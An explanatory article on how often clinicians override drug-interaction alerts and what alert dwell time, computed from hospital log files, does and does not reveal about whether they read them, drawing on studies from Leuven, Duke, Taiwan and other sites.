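# How long clinicians look at drug-interaction alerts before overriding them, and what the time shows

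## How drug-interaction alerts work and how often they are overridden

A drug interaction occurs when one medicine changes the effect of another that the same patient takes. For example, certain antibiotics strengthen the effect of warfarin, which slows blood clotting, so a patient who takes both may bleed. Interactions cause between 5% and 17% of drug-related harm in hospital patients, according to estimates in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (2022), by Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues. No prescriber can remember every dangerous pair, so hospitals and clinics check for them in the software that clinicians use to order drugs. When a newly ordered drug may interact harmfully with another that the patient takes, the software shows a warning called a drug-interaction alert.

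Prescribers override most drug-interaction alerts, meaning they close the warning and go ahead with the order. It is harder to find out what they did before closing it. One clue is dwell time, or how long the alert stays on the screen, which researchers compute from the software's log files. Similarly, an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a person's behalf, may show a confirmation prompt asking that person to approve or refuse its next action. A very quick approval, like a very quick override, raises doubt about whether the person read the message.

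### One order, from entry to override

Van De Sijpe and colleagues describe the alert system at University Hospitals Leuven, a 1,995-bed teaching hospital in Belgium. The ordering software checks drug pairs against DelphiCare, a commercial interaction database with eight severity categories. For example, it looks up the pair when a physician orders a low-molecular-weight heparin, an injected blood thinner, for a patient who already takes a blood-thinning tablet every day. A working group of physicians and pharmacists at the hospital reviewed the interactions in the three most severe categories and re-sorted them into "very severe", "severe" and "other". All milder interactions go into "other" automatically.

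When a physician orders two blood thinners together, the system classes the interaction as very severe and opens a window that interrupts the order. The window shows the severity, the two drugs and the possible effects on the patient. A "more information" button leads to the mechanism, the risk factors, ways to manage the combination and the literature. The physician can cancel the order, or continue by typing a reason and confirming it with a password. A pharmacist later reviews these reasons and writes to the treating physician if the combination still looks dangerous.

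Other hospitals follow the same sequence with different details. At the six US Veterans Affairs medical centres that Grizzle, Mahmood and colleagues (2007) studied in *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, prescribers could cancel the order or override the alert, and had to type a reason only if the agency ranked the interaction as "critical". More often, prescribers pick a reason from a list. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) compared these lists at ten US sites in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, and found that some alert windows let the prescriber cancel the new drug but not stop the old one. A physician who agreed with the alert and preferred to stop the old drug therefore had to override the alert, finish the order, and then remember to stop the old drug separately, and the log recorded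 this like any other override.

The Leuven window is an interruptive alert, which blocks the screen until the user responds. For "severe" interactions the hospital also uses a pop-up, but the physician can close it without giving a reason. For "other" interactions it uses a passive alert, a ribbon in the ordering screen that the physician can consult or ignore. A fourth type, the "hard stop" that nobody can bypass, is rare even for grave interactions. Wright and colleagues recommend a similar division. Their example for a pop-up is clarithromycin with simvastatin, an antibiotic and a cholesterol drug that together can break down muscle and injure the kidneys. Their example for a passive notice is levothyroxine with calcium, where the worst outcome is that the patient absorbs less of the thyroid hormone.

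The difference matters for studies of attention because a passive alert, unlike a pop-up, has no moment when the clinician closes it. *Event Analysis for Automated Estimation of Absent and Persistent Medication Alerts* instead checks whether the flagged problem is still present later. By that measure, 80.9% of the interaction alerts had gone away. This figure can't be compared with those from pop-up studies, even though it seems to show the opposite, because an order can end for reasons unrelated to the alert.

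Interaction alerts also appear alongside other kinds of warnings. Allergy alerts concern allergies in the patient's record, duplicate-drug alerts flag a second order for a medicine the patient already has, and dose alerts flag an amount outside the usual range. Some alerts are purely administrative. In the hospital survey behind *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, physicians most disliked a notice that the pharmacists had stopped checking prescriptions for the day, followed by a notice that the hospital would lose reimbursement because the prescription listed too many drugs. The broader term "dismissal" fits such notices better than "override" because it means closing an alert without acting on it, whether or not an order is involved. Published rates for "medication alerts" often combine several of these kinds and tend to be higher than the rates for interaction alerts alone.

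### How often prescribers override

Between January 2019 and January 2021 the Leuven software produced 38,409 very severe alerts, and prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. These were the gravest warnings the hospital had, and the most laborious to get past. They were also uncommon: physicians wrote over 4.2 million prescriptions in the same period, so fewer than one in a hundred set off an alert of this tier. (They saw the milder pop-ups as well, which the study did not count.)

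The way the software looked for interacting drugs explains much of the overriding. It searched seven days before and after each order and raised an alert if two interacting drugs fell within that span, whether or not the patient would ever take them together. Physicians routinely switch patients from a blood-thinning tablet to heparin injections around an operation, and a correct switch set off the same alert as a dangerous overlap. Pairs of blood thinners produced half of all alerts. Another third involved pairs of drugs that lengthen the QT interval, a phase of the heartbeat visible on an electrocardiogram, and the software did not consider whether the patient's latest recording was normal. Among the 23 most frequent pairs, override rates ranged from 43.4%, for droperidol or pimozide with a macrolide antibiotic, to 94.5%, for two common statins with certain antifungal drugs.

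Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found nearly the same rate at a 326-bed hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia. In 2020 its inpatient software raised 7,098 interaction alerts, about one for every thirteen drug orders, and physicians overrode 6,551 of them (92%). The largest count comes from Wright and colleagues, whose ten US sites had 3,096,348 alerts in 2016. Prescribers overrode 91% of these, with rates ranging from 65% to 95% across sites.

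Reviews that pool override rates give reason to be wary of any single number. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) combined 16 articles and found a rate of 90%, with a confidence interval of 85% to 95%. Chance explains almost none of the variation between those studies. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, found a pooled rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. Villa Zapata, Subbian and colleagues (2022), in *Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, suggest that rates vary because researchers define "override" differently, half of the studies ran for less than a year, and institutions differ in which interactions they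 think warrant an alert.

Their table shows no sign of a decline in override rates. The rate was 88% in the earliest study, from 2002, and 96% in the latest, from 2020. Newer raw counts include other kinds of alerts and other staff. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* reports 850,672 medication alerts of all kinds for 2023, with an override rate of 98%, but pharmacists received the largest share, so the figure is not specific to prescribers or to interaction alerts.

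### What the recorded reasons are worth

Timing overrides is necessary because prescribers don't always give honest and specific reasons for them. Wright and colleagues found 177 override reasons on offer at their ten sites, where the shortest list had three options and the longest had 100. They sorted the reasons into twelve categories. The shares in the table are the study's counts divided by the 2,010,806 overrides that came with a reason.

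| Category of reason | Example of the wording | Overrides | Share | Sites offering it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will monitor or take precautions | "Will monitor patient for interaction" | 795,990 | 39.6% | 5 |
| Not clinically significant | "Inaccurate warning" | 411,782 | 20.5% | 9 |
| Benefit outweighs risk | "No good alternative" | 365,734 | 18.2% | 9 |
| Patient tolerated previously | "Patient tolerated before" | 117,923 | 5.9% | 5 |
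| Dose adjusted | "Have adjusted or will adjust dose" | 101,593 | 5.1% | 3 |
| Not related to interactions | "Patient is NOT pregnant" | 84,911 | 4.2% | 7 |
| Alert is not the recipient's responsibility | "Defer to pharmacist" | 52,886 | 2.6% | 4 |
| Not ordering a medication | "Chart review: no action" | 51,570 | 2.6% | 2 |
| Agreement, though alert was overridden | "Order this agent, will stop other drug" | 11,969 | 0.6% | 3 |
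| See comments | "Other (free text)" | 8,387 | 0.4% | 3 |
| Order is urgent | "Emergency" | 5,220 | 0.3% | 4 |
| Error in data | "Error in data" | 2,841 | 0.1% | 2 |

The top three categories make up 78% of the recorded reasons, but about 56% of all 2.83 million overrides, some of which had no recorded reason. The distribution also depends heavily on two sites that required a reason for every override. They supplied roughly three quarters of the reasons in the table, and one of them alone supplied two thirds. At the other eight sites, where a reason was optional, prescribers gave one for 8% to 82% of overrides.

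There are good grounds to doubt the reasons in the table, although most of them imply that the prescriber weighed a risk and made a plan. Prescribers chose reasons unrelated to interactions almost 85,000 times, which was possible because many sites used one list for allergy, dose, pregnancy and interaction alerts. Wright and colleagues suspect that many users pick the top item or a random one to get on with the order. Choosing "Will monitor", the most popular reason, did not order a blood test or an electrocardiogram in these systems. The prescriber had to do that separately, and the log doesn't show whether they did.

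Requiring prescribers to explain their overrides does not help much. The Veterans Affairs centres required a typed reason for every override of a critical interaction, but 53% of the fields were blank. Grizzle and colleagues think the software may have accepted a press of the space bar or the enter key as an answer. Two pharmacists on the team judged only 20% of the entries for critical interactions useful to a colleague who has to check the order. Prescribers who left the field blank may still have had a reason for the override. They may have regarded the alert as an aid for themselves, or assumed that the pharmacist could see the patient's record.

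Clinicians give similar stock reasons for overriding allergy alerts and interaction alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) lists "will monitor" and "patient tolerated before" among the most common reasons for overriding allergy alerts, and nearly the same phrases for interaction alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* covers 101,492 allergy alerts from 2023, of which clinicians overrode 98.9%. The reason they picked most often, in 42.8% of cases, was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", although the alerts were about allergies. They may have meant to acknowledge the allergy, or they could equally have picked the option nearest the cursor.

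The most telling case is Leuven, where pharmacists reviewed 8,159 overrides of alerts for pairs of blood thinners. The physicians' usual typed reason was "no concurrent therapy", meaning that the patient was changing from one drug to the other without overlap. The pharmacists saw no need to intervene in the great majority of cases, but in 88 the physician had given that reason even though the two drugs did overlap, with a high risk of major bleeding. Van De Sijpe and colleagues interpret this as strong evidence of alert fatigue. That inference is less secure than they suggest, because a physician who meant to stop the first drug and forgot would have left the same record. In either case, the physician had confirmed a false reason with a password.

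### Alert fatigue, and whether anyone read the alert

*Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes alert fatigue as insufficient engagement with alerts, given what the patient's care requires, caused by too many alerts or too many irrelevant ones. The concern is that a clinician who has closed forty useless warnings will close an important forty-first in the same way. Researchers disagree about how to measure alert fatigue, and only one of the 22 systematic reviews examined in the paper gave a working measure. Researchers often use the override rate as a proxy.

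The override rate is a poor measure of engagement, since a prescriber can consider an alert fully and still override it, and may well be right to do so. It is also hard to tell how much engagement an alert needs. Van De Sijpe and colleagues surveyed the Leuven physicians, and 131 of the 173 whose answers they analysed said they had not opened the detailed information behind any interaction alert in the previous three months. Yet 84 said that an alert had led them to change a prescription in that time, so a good many must have acted on the short text alone. Only about one physician in ten replied, and they relied on memory, but their answers suggest that a brief look can be enough.

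The override rate shows how often physicians proceed past an alert, but not whether they read it. Suppose two physicians override the same warning about the QT interval. One reads it, remembers that the patient's electrocardiogram was normal that morning, and proceeds. The other recognises the window and closes it without reading it. Both are counted as overrides, and both physicians may well have entered "will monitor". Villa Zapata and colleagues doubt that the override rate is the right metric, and write that capturing the user's intention takes additional data.

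## How dwell time is computed from log files, and the first results for drug interactions

Dwell time supplies some of that additional data, and many hospitals already have what they need to compute it. When an electronic health record shows an interruptive alert, the software writes an entry in a log file. Chen, Cutrona and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, used the logs of Epic, a commercial record system, to study alerts that remind staff in cancer clinics to ask patients about smoking. The entries showed which alert had fired, during which patient's visit, and what had triggered it. They also gave the time the alert fired, the time the clinician responded, what the clinician did and any reason for overriding. Dwell time is the difference between the two times:

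dwell time = closing time − opening time

An alert that opens at 9:14:02 and closes at 9:14:06 has a dwell time of four seconds. The calculation is the same whether the prescriber cancels the order or overrides the alert. Dwell time also includes typing, so at Leuven it would include the time physicians took to enter the required reason and password.

The method needs no observer and works on alerts from years ago, but it requires a log that holds both times, and some logs don't. Researchers at Duke University, for example, could not time drug-interaction alerts in their own system. At a 726-bed hospital in Taiwan, the program that logged alerts kept the text of each message but not how long it stayed open. *A Tool to Retrieve Alert Dwell Time* (2021) describes how researchers wrote a second program that ran on the clinicians' computers and recorded how long each window stayed at the front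 of the screen, though not the text inside it. They then paired the two sets of records by computer address, date and smallest gap in time, and kept a pair only if the window's title and the message matched one of 501 known combinations. The matching took about four days.

The Taiwanese program stops timing if a physician leaves an alert open and switches to another program to look something up, whereas the subtraction above keeps counting until the alert closes. Other measures with similar names have little to do with attention. *Event Analysis for Automated Estimation of Absent and Persistent Medication Alerts* reports a median "display duration" of two days for interaction alerts, but this is how long a passive notice stayed on display during a hospital stay.

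### One abandoned screen in five

Deciding how to handle the results is harder than the subtraction, because a few alerts stay open for a very long time. For example, a log might hold the following five invented alerts.

| Alert | Opened | Closed | Dwell time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 09:14:02 | 09:14:06 | 4 s |
| B | 09:31:47 | 09:31:54 | 7 s |
| C | 10:05:20 | 10:25:20 | 1,200 s |
| D | 11:12:33 | 11:12:41 | 8 s |
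| E | 13:40:09 | 13:40:20 | 11 s |

Alert C stayed open for 20 minutes, perhaps because the physician went to see a patient without closing it. The mean of the five dwell times is 1,230 divided by 5, or 246 seconds, which is over four minutes and not close to any of the five times. The median, the middle value when the times are in order, is 8 seconds.

A researcher may decide that nobody spends 20 minutes reading an alert and remove every dwell time above ten minutes. The four remaining dwell times have a mean and median of 7.5 seconds. Another researcher may keep alert C but count it as ten minutes.

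| Treatment of alert C | Alerts counted | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it as it is | 5 | 246 s | 8 s |
| Remove it (10-minute cut-off) | 4 | 7.5 s | 7.5 s |
| Count it as 10 minutes | 5 | 126 s | 8 s |

The same log therefore gives a mean of four minutes, two minutes or under eight seconds, while the median hardly changes. If one alert in every hundred stays open for 20 minutes and the other 99 close after 8 seconds, the mean is about 20 seconds, however many alerts the log holds. The longest dwell time in the Taiwanese data was 9,186.9 seconds, over two and a half hours, which the researchers attributed to a user who was away from the keyboard.

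For this reason, studies of dwell time usually report medians. However, a median can't give the total time that alerts take up. Multiplying the median of 8 seconds by the five alerts in the example gives 40 seconds, but the windows were open for 1,230 seconds in all, or 30 without alert C. The total has to be calculated from the mean, which depends on how researchers treat abandoned screens.

A cut-off relies on a guess about what the clinician was doing. The physician who left alert C open may have been at the patient's bedside or on the phone with a pharmacist about that interaction, and the log entry would be the same either way. If the physician was talking to the pharmacist, the ten-minute rule removes the one alert that led to a long deliberation.

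### Clocks, shared windows and units

Many logs record only whole seconds, which makes short dwell times hard to measure accurately. If a log drops the fractions, an alert that opens at 9:14:02.9 and closes at 9:14:04.1 is recorded as open for 2 seconds, though it was open for 1.2. An alert that opens at 9:14:02.1 and closes at 9:14:03.9 is recorded as open for 1 second, though it was open for 1.8. The error is always less than a second, which matters little when the typical alert stays open for eight seconds but a great deal when it stays open for one or two.

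Timing from video can also be imprecise. Baysari, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance*, recorded students' screens as they responded to simulated prescribing alerts. Every median and quartile they report is a multiple of 0.6 seconds, or one hundredth of a minute, which was probably the smallest step in their timing.

More precise timing can record events that have nothing to do with a human decision. Among the ten most common kinds of alert in the Taiwanese hospital, one had a median dwell time of 0.027 seconds, too short for anyone to see the window, decide and click. The software may have closed the window itself, or another window may have covered it at once. The researchers excluded the 12% of alerts whose times were missing, mostly because clinicians had switched off the timing program before they began seeing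 patients. They also excluded rare kinds of alert, but neither exclusion removes times that are too short to reflect a human decision. Those times lower the median, just as abandoned screens raise the mean.

One window may also hold several alerts. Suppose a physician orders an antibiotic for a patient who takes three medicines that interact with it, and the software lists all three warnings together. If the physician closes the window after 12 seconds, a log with one row per warning shows three dwell times of 12 seconds, or 36 in total. Dividing the 12 seconds by three gives 4 seconds per warning, assuming the physician gave each equal attention. Excluding windows with more than one warning avoids the problem, but it also excludes the patients with the most interacting drugs. Baysari and colleagues avoided the problem in their experiment by showing no more than one alert per order, which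 hospitals can't do.

Conversely, one alert can open several windows. The smoking alerts that Chen and colleagues studied came back after ten minutes if a clinician postponed them, or when someone reopened the patient's chart. The study found an average handling time of 50 to 67 seconds per visit, depending on the alert and on whether the clinician completed or postponed it. This is much longer than a dwell time of a few seconds, but it is measured per visit, not per window. The alerts also asked staff to question patients or discuss treatment with them, so part of the time may have been conversation.

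The Taiwanese study analyzed dwell time by kind of alert. Across the 100 most common kinds, the median was 1.3 seconds and the range was 0.03 to 3 seconds. Some individual alerts lasted far longer, so the study must have first given each kind a single typical value. A kind that fired 1,201 times therefore counted as much as one that fired 760,690 times, and the median over all alerts could well be different.

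### The first measurements

In *Alert dwell time*, McDaniel, Burlison and colleagues (2015) tested whether they could compute dwell time from old log files, using three years of drug-interaction alerts from a children's hospital in the United States. The hospital was probably St. Jude Children's Research Hospital in Memphis, since St. Jude's *Customized drug interaction alerts address alert fatigue, protect patients* (2019) lists two members of the team, Donald Baker and James Hoffman, in the hospital's group that works on such alerts. After exclusions, they had 25,965 alerts about 777 drug pairs, or about 24 alerts a day and an average of 33 for each pair.

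The median dwell time was 8 seconds. The shortest was one second and the longest 4,913 seconds, nearly 82 minutes. The interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the values, was 8 seconds. Most dwell times were therefore fairly close together, but a small number were far longer.

McDaniel and colleagues also compared groups of alerts. Because the times were so lopsided, they used the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all the values from two groups together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. The test uses only the ranks, so it makes no difference whether the longest alert lasted 20 minutes or 80. An abandoned screen still counts as a long dwell time, but it affects the result much less than it would in a comparison of means.

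Residents, who are physicians still in specialist training, kept alerts open longer than other prescribers. They may have read more because they knew less about the drugs, or they may have been slower with the software. They may also have seen different alerts because they ordered different medicines. The test treats each alert as a separate observation, although one busy resident may have closed hundreds of them, so a few slow individuals could account for some of the gap.

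Prescribers also closed the ten most common interaction alerts faster than alerts that appeared only once in the three years. Baysari and colleagues, describing the study later, give the medians as 7 and 11 seconds. This finding is the usual basis for the claim that people spend less time on alerts they have seen before. It fits that claim, but the study compared different drug pairs and did not follow individual prescribers as they saw the same pair repeatedly. Rare pairs may also be more dangerous or have longer messages, and either could account for the four extra seconds.

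Sources disagree on the size of the study. McDaniel and colleagues computed dwell times for 25,965 alerts, and the 8-second median comes from those. McGreevey, Mallozzi and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Alert Burden in Electronic Health Records*, also put the number at nearly 26,000, but Baysari and colleagues write that the study covered over 100,000. The larger figure may be the size of the dataset before exclusions. If so, the study left out about three alerts in four, and the rule for excluding them could have affected the median more than any of the choices above. If not, the larger figure is a mistake.

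The paper appeared online in October 2015, so even the most recent alerts in it fired about eleven years ago. No study published between 2020 and 2026 appears to have used hospital logs to repeat the measurement for interaction alerts alone. In 2019 St. Jude announced that its researchers had reduced the number of interaction alerts at the hospital. If the logs did come from St. Jude, the hospital has since changed the set of alerts that was measured.

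The Taiwanese figures are newer, covering December 2019 to February 2021, but they don't show that prescribers have sped up. They come from 3.7 million alerts of every kind at outpatient clinics, and an earlier study by the same team found that up to 80% of the hospital's alerts were administrative. The difference between 8 seconds and 1.3 seconds may reflect the content of the alerts, the way the windows closed, the clock, or the unit.

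The 8 seconds also seem to have been mistaken for the time it takes to read an alert. According to *A Tool to Retrieve Alert Dwell Time*, previous studies found that physicians take 8 to 10 seconds to read an alert completely, and the Taiwanese researchers took their own much shorter times as a sign that physicians weren't reading. If the lower end of that range comes from McDaniel and colleagues, it is a misreading, because they measured how long alerts stayed open and didn't check how much of the text the prescribers had read.

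### Time per alert after a hospital cuts its alerts

If prescribers hurry because they see too many alerts, they should slow down when a hospital shows them fewer. *Think time* (Schreiber, Gregoire and colleagues, 2017) looked at clinicians' behaviour after a reduction in drug-interaction alerts. A paper by McGreevey, Schreiber and colleagues seems to describe the same change. Clinicians stopped seeing alerts for 18 drug pairs, including warfarin with enoxaparin, two blood thinners. The rate of interaction alerts fell by 10.3%, but the override rate remained at 96.7%. This summary covers only alert counts and overrides, so it doesn't show whether clinicians spent longer on each remaining alert.

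Even a longer median would have been hard to interpret, because removing alerts changes the mixture that remains. Suppose a hospital has 100 alerts, 60 for familiar drug pairs that prescribers always close in 7 seconds and 40 for unfamiliar pairs that they always close in 11. The median is 7 seconds. If the hospital hides half of the familiar alerts, leaving 30 familiar and 40 unfamiliar, the median rises to 11 seconds even though prescribers spend no longer on any alert. A fair comparison would use the same drug pairs, and preferably the same prescribers, before and after the cut.

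Cutting alerts by about a tenth is also a weak test. A prescriber who used to see ten interaction alerts a week would now see nine, and might well not notice. Even if the time per alert had stayed the same, a large cut might still have changed it.

### What eight seconds cost

McGreevey and colleagues converted the median dwell time into a dollar cost, using an estimate by Schreiber and colleagues that an hour of a physician's time costs between $108 and $234. An alert that stays open for 8 seconds costs $0.24 at the lower rate (3 cents per second) and $0.52 at the higher rate (6.5 cents per second).

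The time and cost are small for a single hospital. The hospital in Medina that Alanazi and colleagues studied had 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020. At 8 seconds each, they would have taken about 16 hours of physicians' time that year, worth between $1,700 and $3,700 at these American rates. The ten US sites that Wright and colleagues studied had over three million alerts in 2016, which by the same calculation would have taken about 6,900 hours, worth between $740,000 and $1.6 million.

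These totals are rough. Other hospitals may have had a different median, and multiplying the number of alerts by the median leaves out the long tail of alerts that stayed open for minutes. Using the mean would produce a larger total, but part of it would come from physicians who had walked away and were doing something else. The totals also cover only the seconds in which the window was open, not the time a physician needs to return to the task after an interruption, which could easily be longer than the interruption itself.

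McGreevey and colleagues reason that much of this time is probably lost productivity, since prescribers override over 90% of interaction alerts. That inference doesn't hold for overrides in which the prescriber weighed the warning first. McGreevey and colleagues limit the estimate to interaction alerts because the 8-second figure came from those alone.

### What happens while the window is open, and after it closes

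The log records how long an alert window was open, but not whether anyone read the alert. A physician may keep an alert open while talking to the patient, and one who recognises the two drug names may take in the whole message in two seconds. Finding out where someone looked requires an eye-tracking camera, which researchers have used with pharmacists. Direct observation can also help. In an earlier study, Baysari and colleagues followed teams of doctors on ward rounds and saw them override most alerts and rarely read the content.

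Researchers don't agree on whether a short dwell time is good or bad. Baysari and colleagues expect it to be shorter when people don't read an alert in full, but they also cite experiments in which a better layout led to faster responses, which counted as a gain in efficiency. The log would show the same dwell time for a redesigned alert that a prescriber understands in three seconds and an old one that a prescriber ignores for three seconds.

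Dwell time also excludes anything the prescriber does after the alert closes. Prescribers must often close an interruptive alert before they can check the patient's latest potassium level in the same software, so even a careful check is not counted.

Amroze, Field and colleagues (2019), in *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*, studied 799 non-interruptive alerts sent to the electronic inboxes of 75 primary care physicians in Massachusetts. The alerts came from a trial in 2010 and 2011, and each concerned an older patient who had just left hospital. Most only gave information about new or high-risk medicines, while 169 recommended a test and 37 contained an interaction warning or dose-change advice.

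An audit log records what each user viewed or changed and when, but its codes were hard to understand. To work out what they meant, a physician opened alerts for made-up patients and clicked through their charts, while a data manager looked for the entries that each click produced. The researchers could then follow what a physician did in the five minutes after opening a real alert.

The necessary data were available for 616 alerts that the intended physician had opened. In 208 cases, about a third, the physician went straight to that patient's chart and spent a median of 64 seconds on the alert and the chart together. In the other 408, the physician moved on to a different patient or did nothing more in the record for five minutes, and the alert stayed on the screen for a median of 15 seconds. The mean was 26 seconds, so here too a few long displays raised the average.

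On this evidence, two thirds of the alerts had no effect. Amroze and colleagues then extended the period to the end of the following day and included alerts that a colleague of the physician had opened. They found that physicians had taken some action in the patient's record after another 330 alerts, which brought the total to 538 of 799, or 67%. A physician who glanced at an alert between two appointments and dealt with it that evening would look inattentive if only the first five minutes were counted.

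The longer period includes actions that the alert didn't cause. "Action" here included looking at any part of the patient's record, which a doctor has many reasons to do when an elderly patient has just come home from hospital. Only 154 alerts (19%) were followed by a look at the patient's medication list or an order for a medicine. In the trial that produced the alerts, they neither increased visits to the doctor nor reduced returns to hospital. The 67% is therefore best treated as an upper limit on the share of alerts that physicians followed up in the record. It also can't be applied to interaction alerts, which appear while a prescriber is making the decision, not hours or days later.

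There is some evidence of the same delay with interruptive alerts. HealthExec's *JAMIA: High alert overrides, low adherence hinder CDS success*, a trade-press report on research led by Allison McCoy of Vanderbilt University, says clinicians overrode 82% of warnings about drugs for patients with kidney injury but changed or stopped 47% of the drugs within 24 hours. Some clinicians probably overrode the alert to finish what they were doing, then returned to the prescription. Others may have changed it because of a new blood test or a pharmacist's call. Baysari and colleagues mention a study in which observers watched prescribers at work and found that some overridden alerts still led them to discuss the information with the patient, an effect no log would capture.

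## How dwell time varies with the kind of alert and the way it is closed

The 8-second median that McDaniel and colleagues reported covers one kind of alert at one hospital. The largest comparison between kinds is *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (Elias, Peterson and colleagues, 2019), which timed 1,226,644 interruptive alerts in Duke University's health system in North Carolina. It left out drug-interaction and duplicate-drug alerts because the system could not time either accurately. The Duke figures can therefore be compared with the 8-second median, but they do not show how long clinicians look at drug-interaction alerts.

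### Four groups of alerts at Duke

The alerts went to 3,796 physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners at three hospitals and all of Duke's outpatient clinics over 17 months, from June 2015 to November 2016. The log recorded times to a tenth of a second, and the researchers excluded any alert that stayed open for more than ten minutes. Two researchers independently sorted the 75 most common alerts, which made up over 95% of the total, into four groups by message.

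Alerts about missing data prompted the clinician to enter information such as the patient's dosing weight. Billing and documentation alerts flagged problems such as a missing admission order. Alerts about forgotten actions reminded the clinician, for example, to make a decision on a flu vaccine or to offer sunglasses to a patient with dilated eyes. Patient-safety alerts, the closest in the study to drug-interaction alerts, warned of dangers such as a blood thinner ordered for a patient who still had an epidural in place.

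| Group | Hospital: alerts per month | Hospital: median (middle half) | Clinics: alerts per month | Clinics: median (middle half) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data | 26,126 | 2.1 s (1.4–3.2) | 6,805 | 3.3 s (2.5–4.9) |
| Billing and documentation | 6,824 | 2.6 s (2.3–4.3) | 1,110 | 4.4 s (2.3–7.0) |
| Forgotten action | 17,812 | 2.2 s (1.3–3.5) | 10,410 | 3.7 s (2.7–4.5) |
| Patient safety | 2,342 | 5.2 s (2.3–11.7) | 728 | 5.3 s (3.1–11.4) |
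| All | 53,103 | 2.4 s (1.4–3.8) | 19,052 | 3.6 s (2.9–5.5) |

Half of the hospital alerts closed within 2.4 seconds and half of the clinic alerts within 3.6. The clinic median was higher in every group, though only by a tenth of a second for safety alerts, so a different mixture of alerts doesn't explain the gap. Elias and colleagues offer no reason for it. Clinicians in an outpatient clinic often have the patient in the room, and some may have been talking while the window was open. (The paper also gives an overall median of 2.2 seconds, which must be an error, because the median of two combined groups can't be lower than both of their medians.)

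In the hospitals, clinicians closed 26.4% of alerts in under 2 seconds, 67.4% in under 3 and 80.1% in under 4. The clinic figures were 9.0%, 38.8% and 62.2%. If alerts that close too quickly are counted as "ignored", moving the cut-off from 2 seconds to 3 raises the share of ignored hospital alerts from about a quarter to two thirds.

Elias and colleagues think that clinicians responded out of habit to many of the alerts they closed in under 2 seconds, and they suggest that hospitals consider switching off alerts that routinely close that fast. They also accept that clinicians may recognise a familiar message and respond to it sensibly in that time. But 2 seconds is too short to read some of the messages in full. The message about the missing dosing weight, one of the three most common in its group, has 36 words. It takes nine seconds to read at 240 words a minute, an ordinary pace for silent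 reading, and the group's hospital median dwell time was 2.1 seconds. Most clinicians who saw that message probably didn't read it to the end, though they may have recognised it.

Safety alerts stayed open longest, with a median of 5.2 seconds against 2.6 for the other three groups combined. In the hospitals, they accounted for 4.4% of alerts but 11.6% of the time clinicians spent on alerts. Their times also varied the most. A quarter of the hospital safety alerts closed within 2.3 seconds, about as fast as a typical alert of any kind, while another quarter stayed open for more than 11.7 seconds.

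The clinician's role made less difference than the kind of alert. Residents and fully qualified physicians both spent about 174 seconds a month on alerts, and physician assistants and nurse practitioners spent about 130, largely because they saw different numbers of alerts. McDaniel and colleagues, by contrast, found that residents kept interaction alerts open longer. The 5% of Duke clinicians who saw the most alerts averaged 169 a month and spent 788 seconds on them, or 4.7 seconds per alert, compared with 4.8 across all clinicians. These are means, so the typical response may still differ.

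### What the clinician has to do to close the window

Elias and colleagues found that dwell time varied more with the action that closed an alert than with the kind of alert. They also suggest that dwell time may correspond to clinical importance, as it would if clinicians paid more attention when a patient was in danger.

| Closing action | Hospital: alerts | Hospital: median (middle half) | Clinics: alerts | Clinics: median (middle half) |
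|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the alert | 455,908 | 2.2 s (1.6–3.2) | 175,309 | 3.5 s (2.2–4.5) |
| Cancel or exit | 406,516 | 2.5 s (2.1–3.9) | 124,464 | 3.1 s (2.9–5.6) |
| Change an order | 23,455 | 3.1 s (2.9–6.5) | 11,627 | 3.4 s (2.8–7.1) |
| Type a response or pick one from a menu | 16,873 | 7.1 s (4.2–15.0) | 12,492 | 6.0 s (4.7–12.3) |

In the hospitals, alerts that took one click to accept stayed open for a median of 2.2 seconds, while those that required a typed or menu response stayed open for 7.1 seconds. Typing a few words or finding the right line in a menu takes several seconds even without thinking about the warning. Clinicians took almost as long to accept an alert as to cancel it, so dwell time doesn't distinguish the two responses.

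Elias and colleagues point out that safety alerts were more likely to require a typed acknowledgement or a changed order, so longer dwell times on these alerts may not mean that clinicians paid them more attention. Suppose that clinicians spend exactly 2 seconds on every alert that needs one click and 7 seconds on every alert that needs a typed response, whatever the alert is about. If 2% of routine alerts and 60% of safety alerts need typing, the mean dwell time is 2.1 seconds for routine alerts and 5 seconds for safety alerts. In this example, the mean for safety alerts is more than twice as long only because more of them need typing.

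The study doesn't report how many of the safety alerts needed typing, but its two tables give an upper limit. Clinics had about 12,400 safety alerts over the 17 months and 12,492 typed or menu responses, so typing could account for all of the longer times there. Hospitals had about 39,800 safety alerts and only 16,873 such responses, so at most 42% of the safety alerts can have ended that way. If 42% did, and clinicians closed the other 58% as fast as ordinary one-click alerts, a quarter of the typed alerts and at least three quarters of the rest would have closed by 4.2 seconds. That is 54% of the total, so the median would be below 4.2 seconds. The actual median was 5.2 seconds, so typing alone probably doesn't explain the longer times in hospitals.

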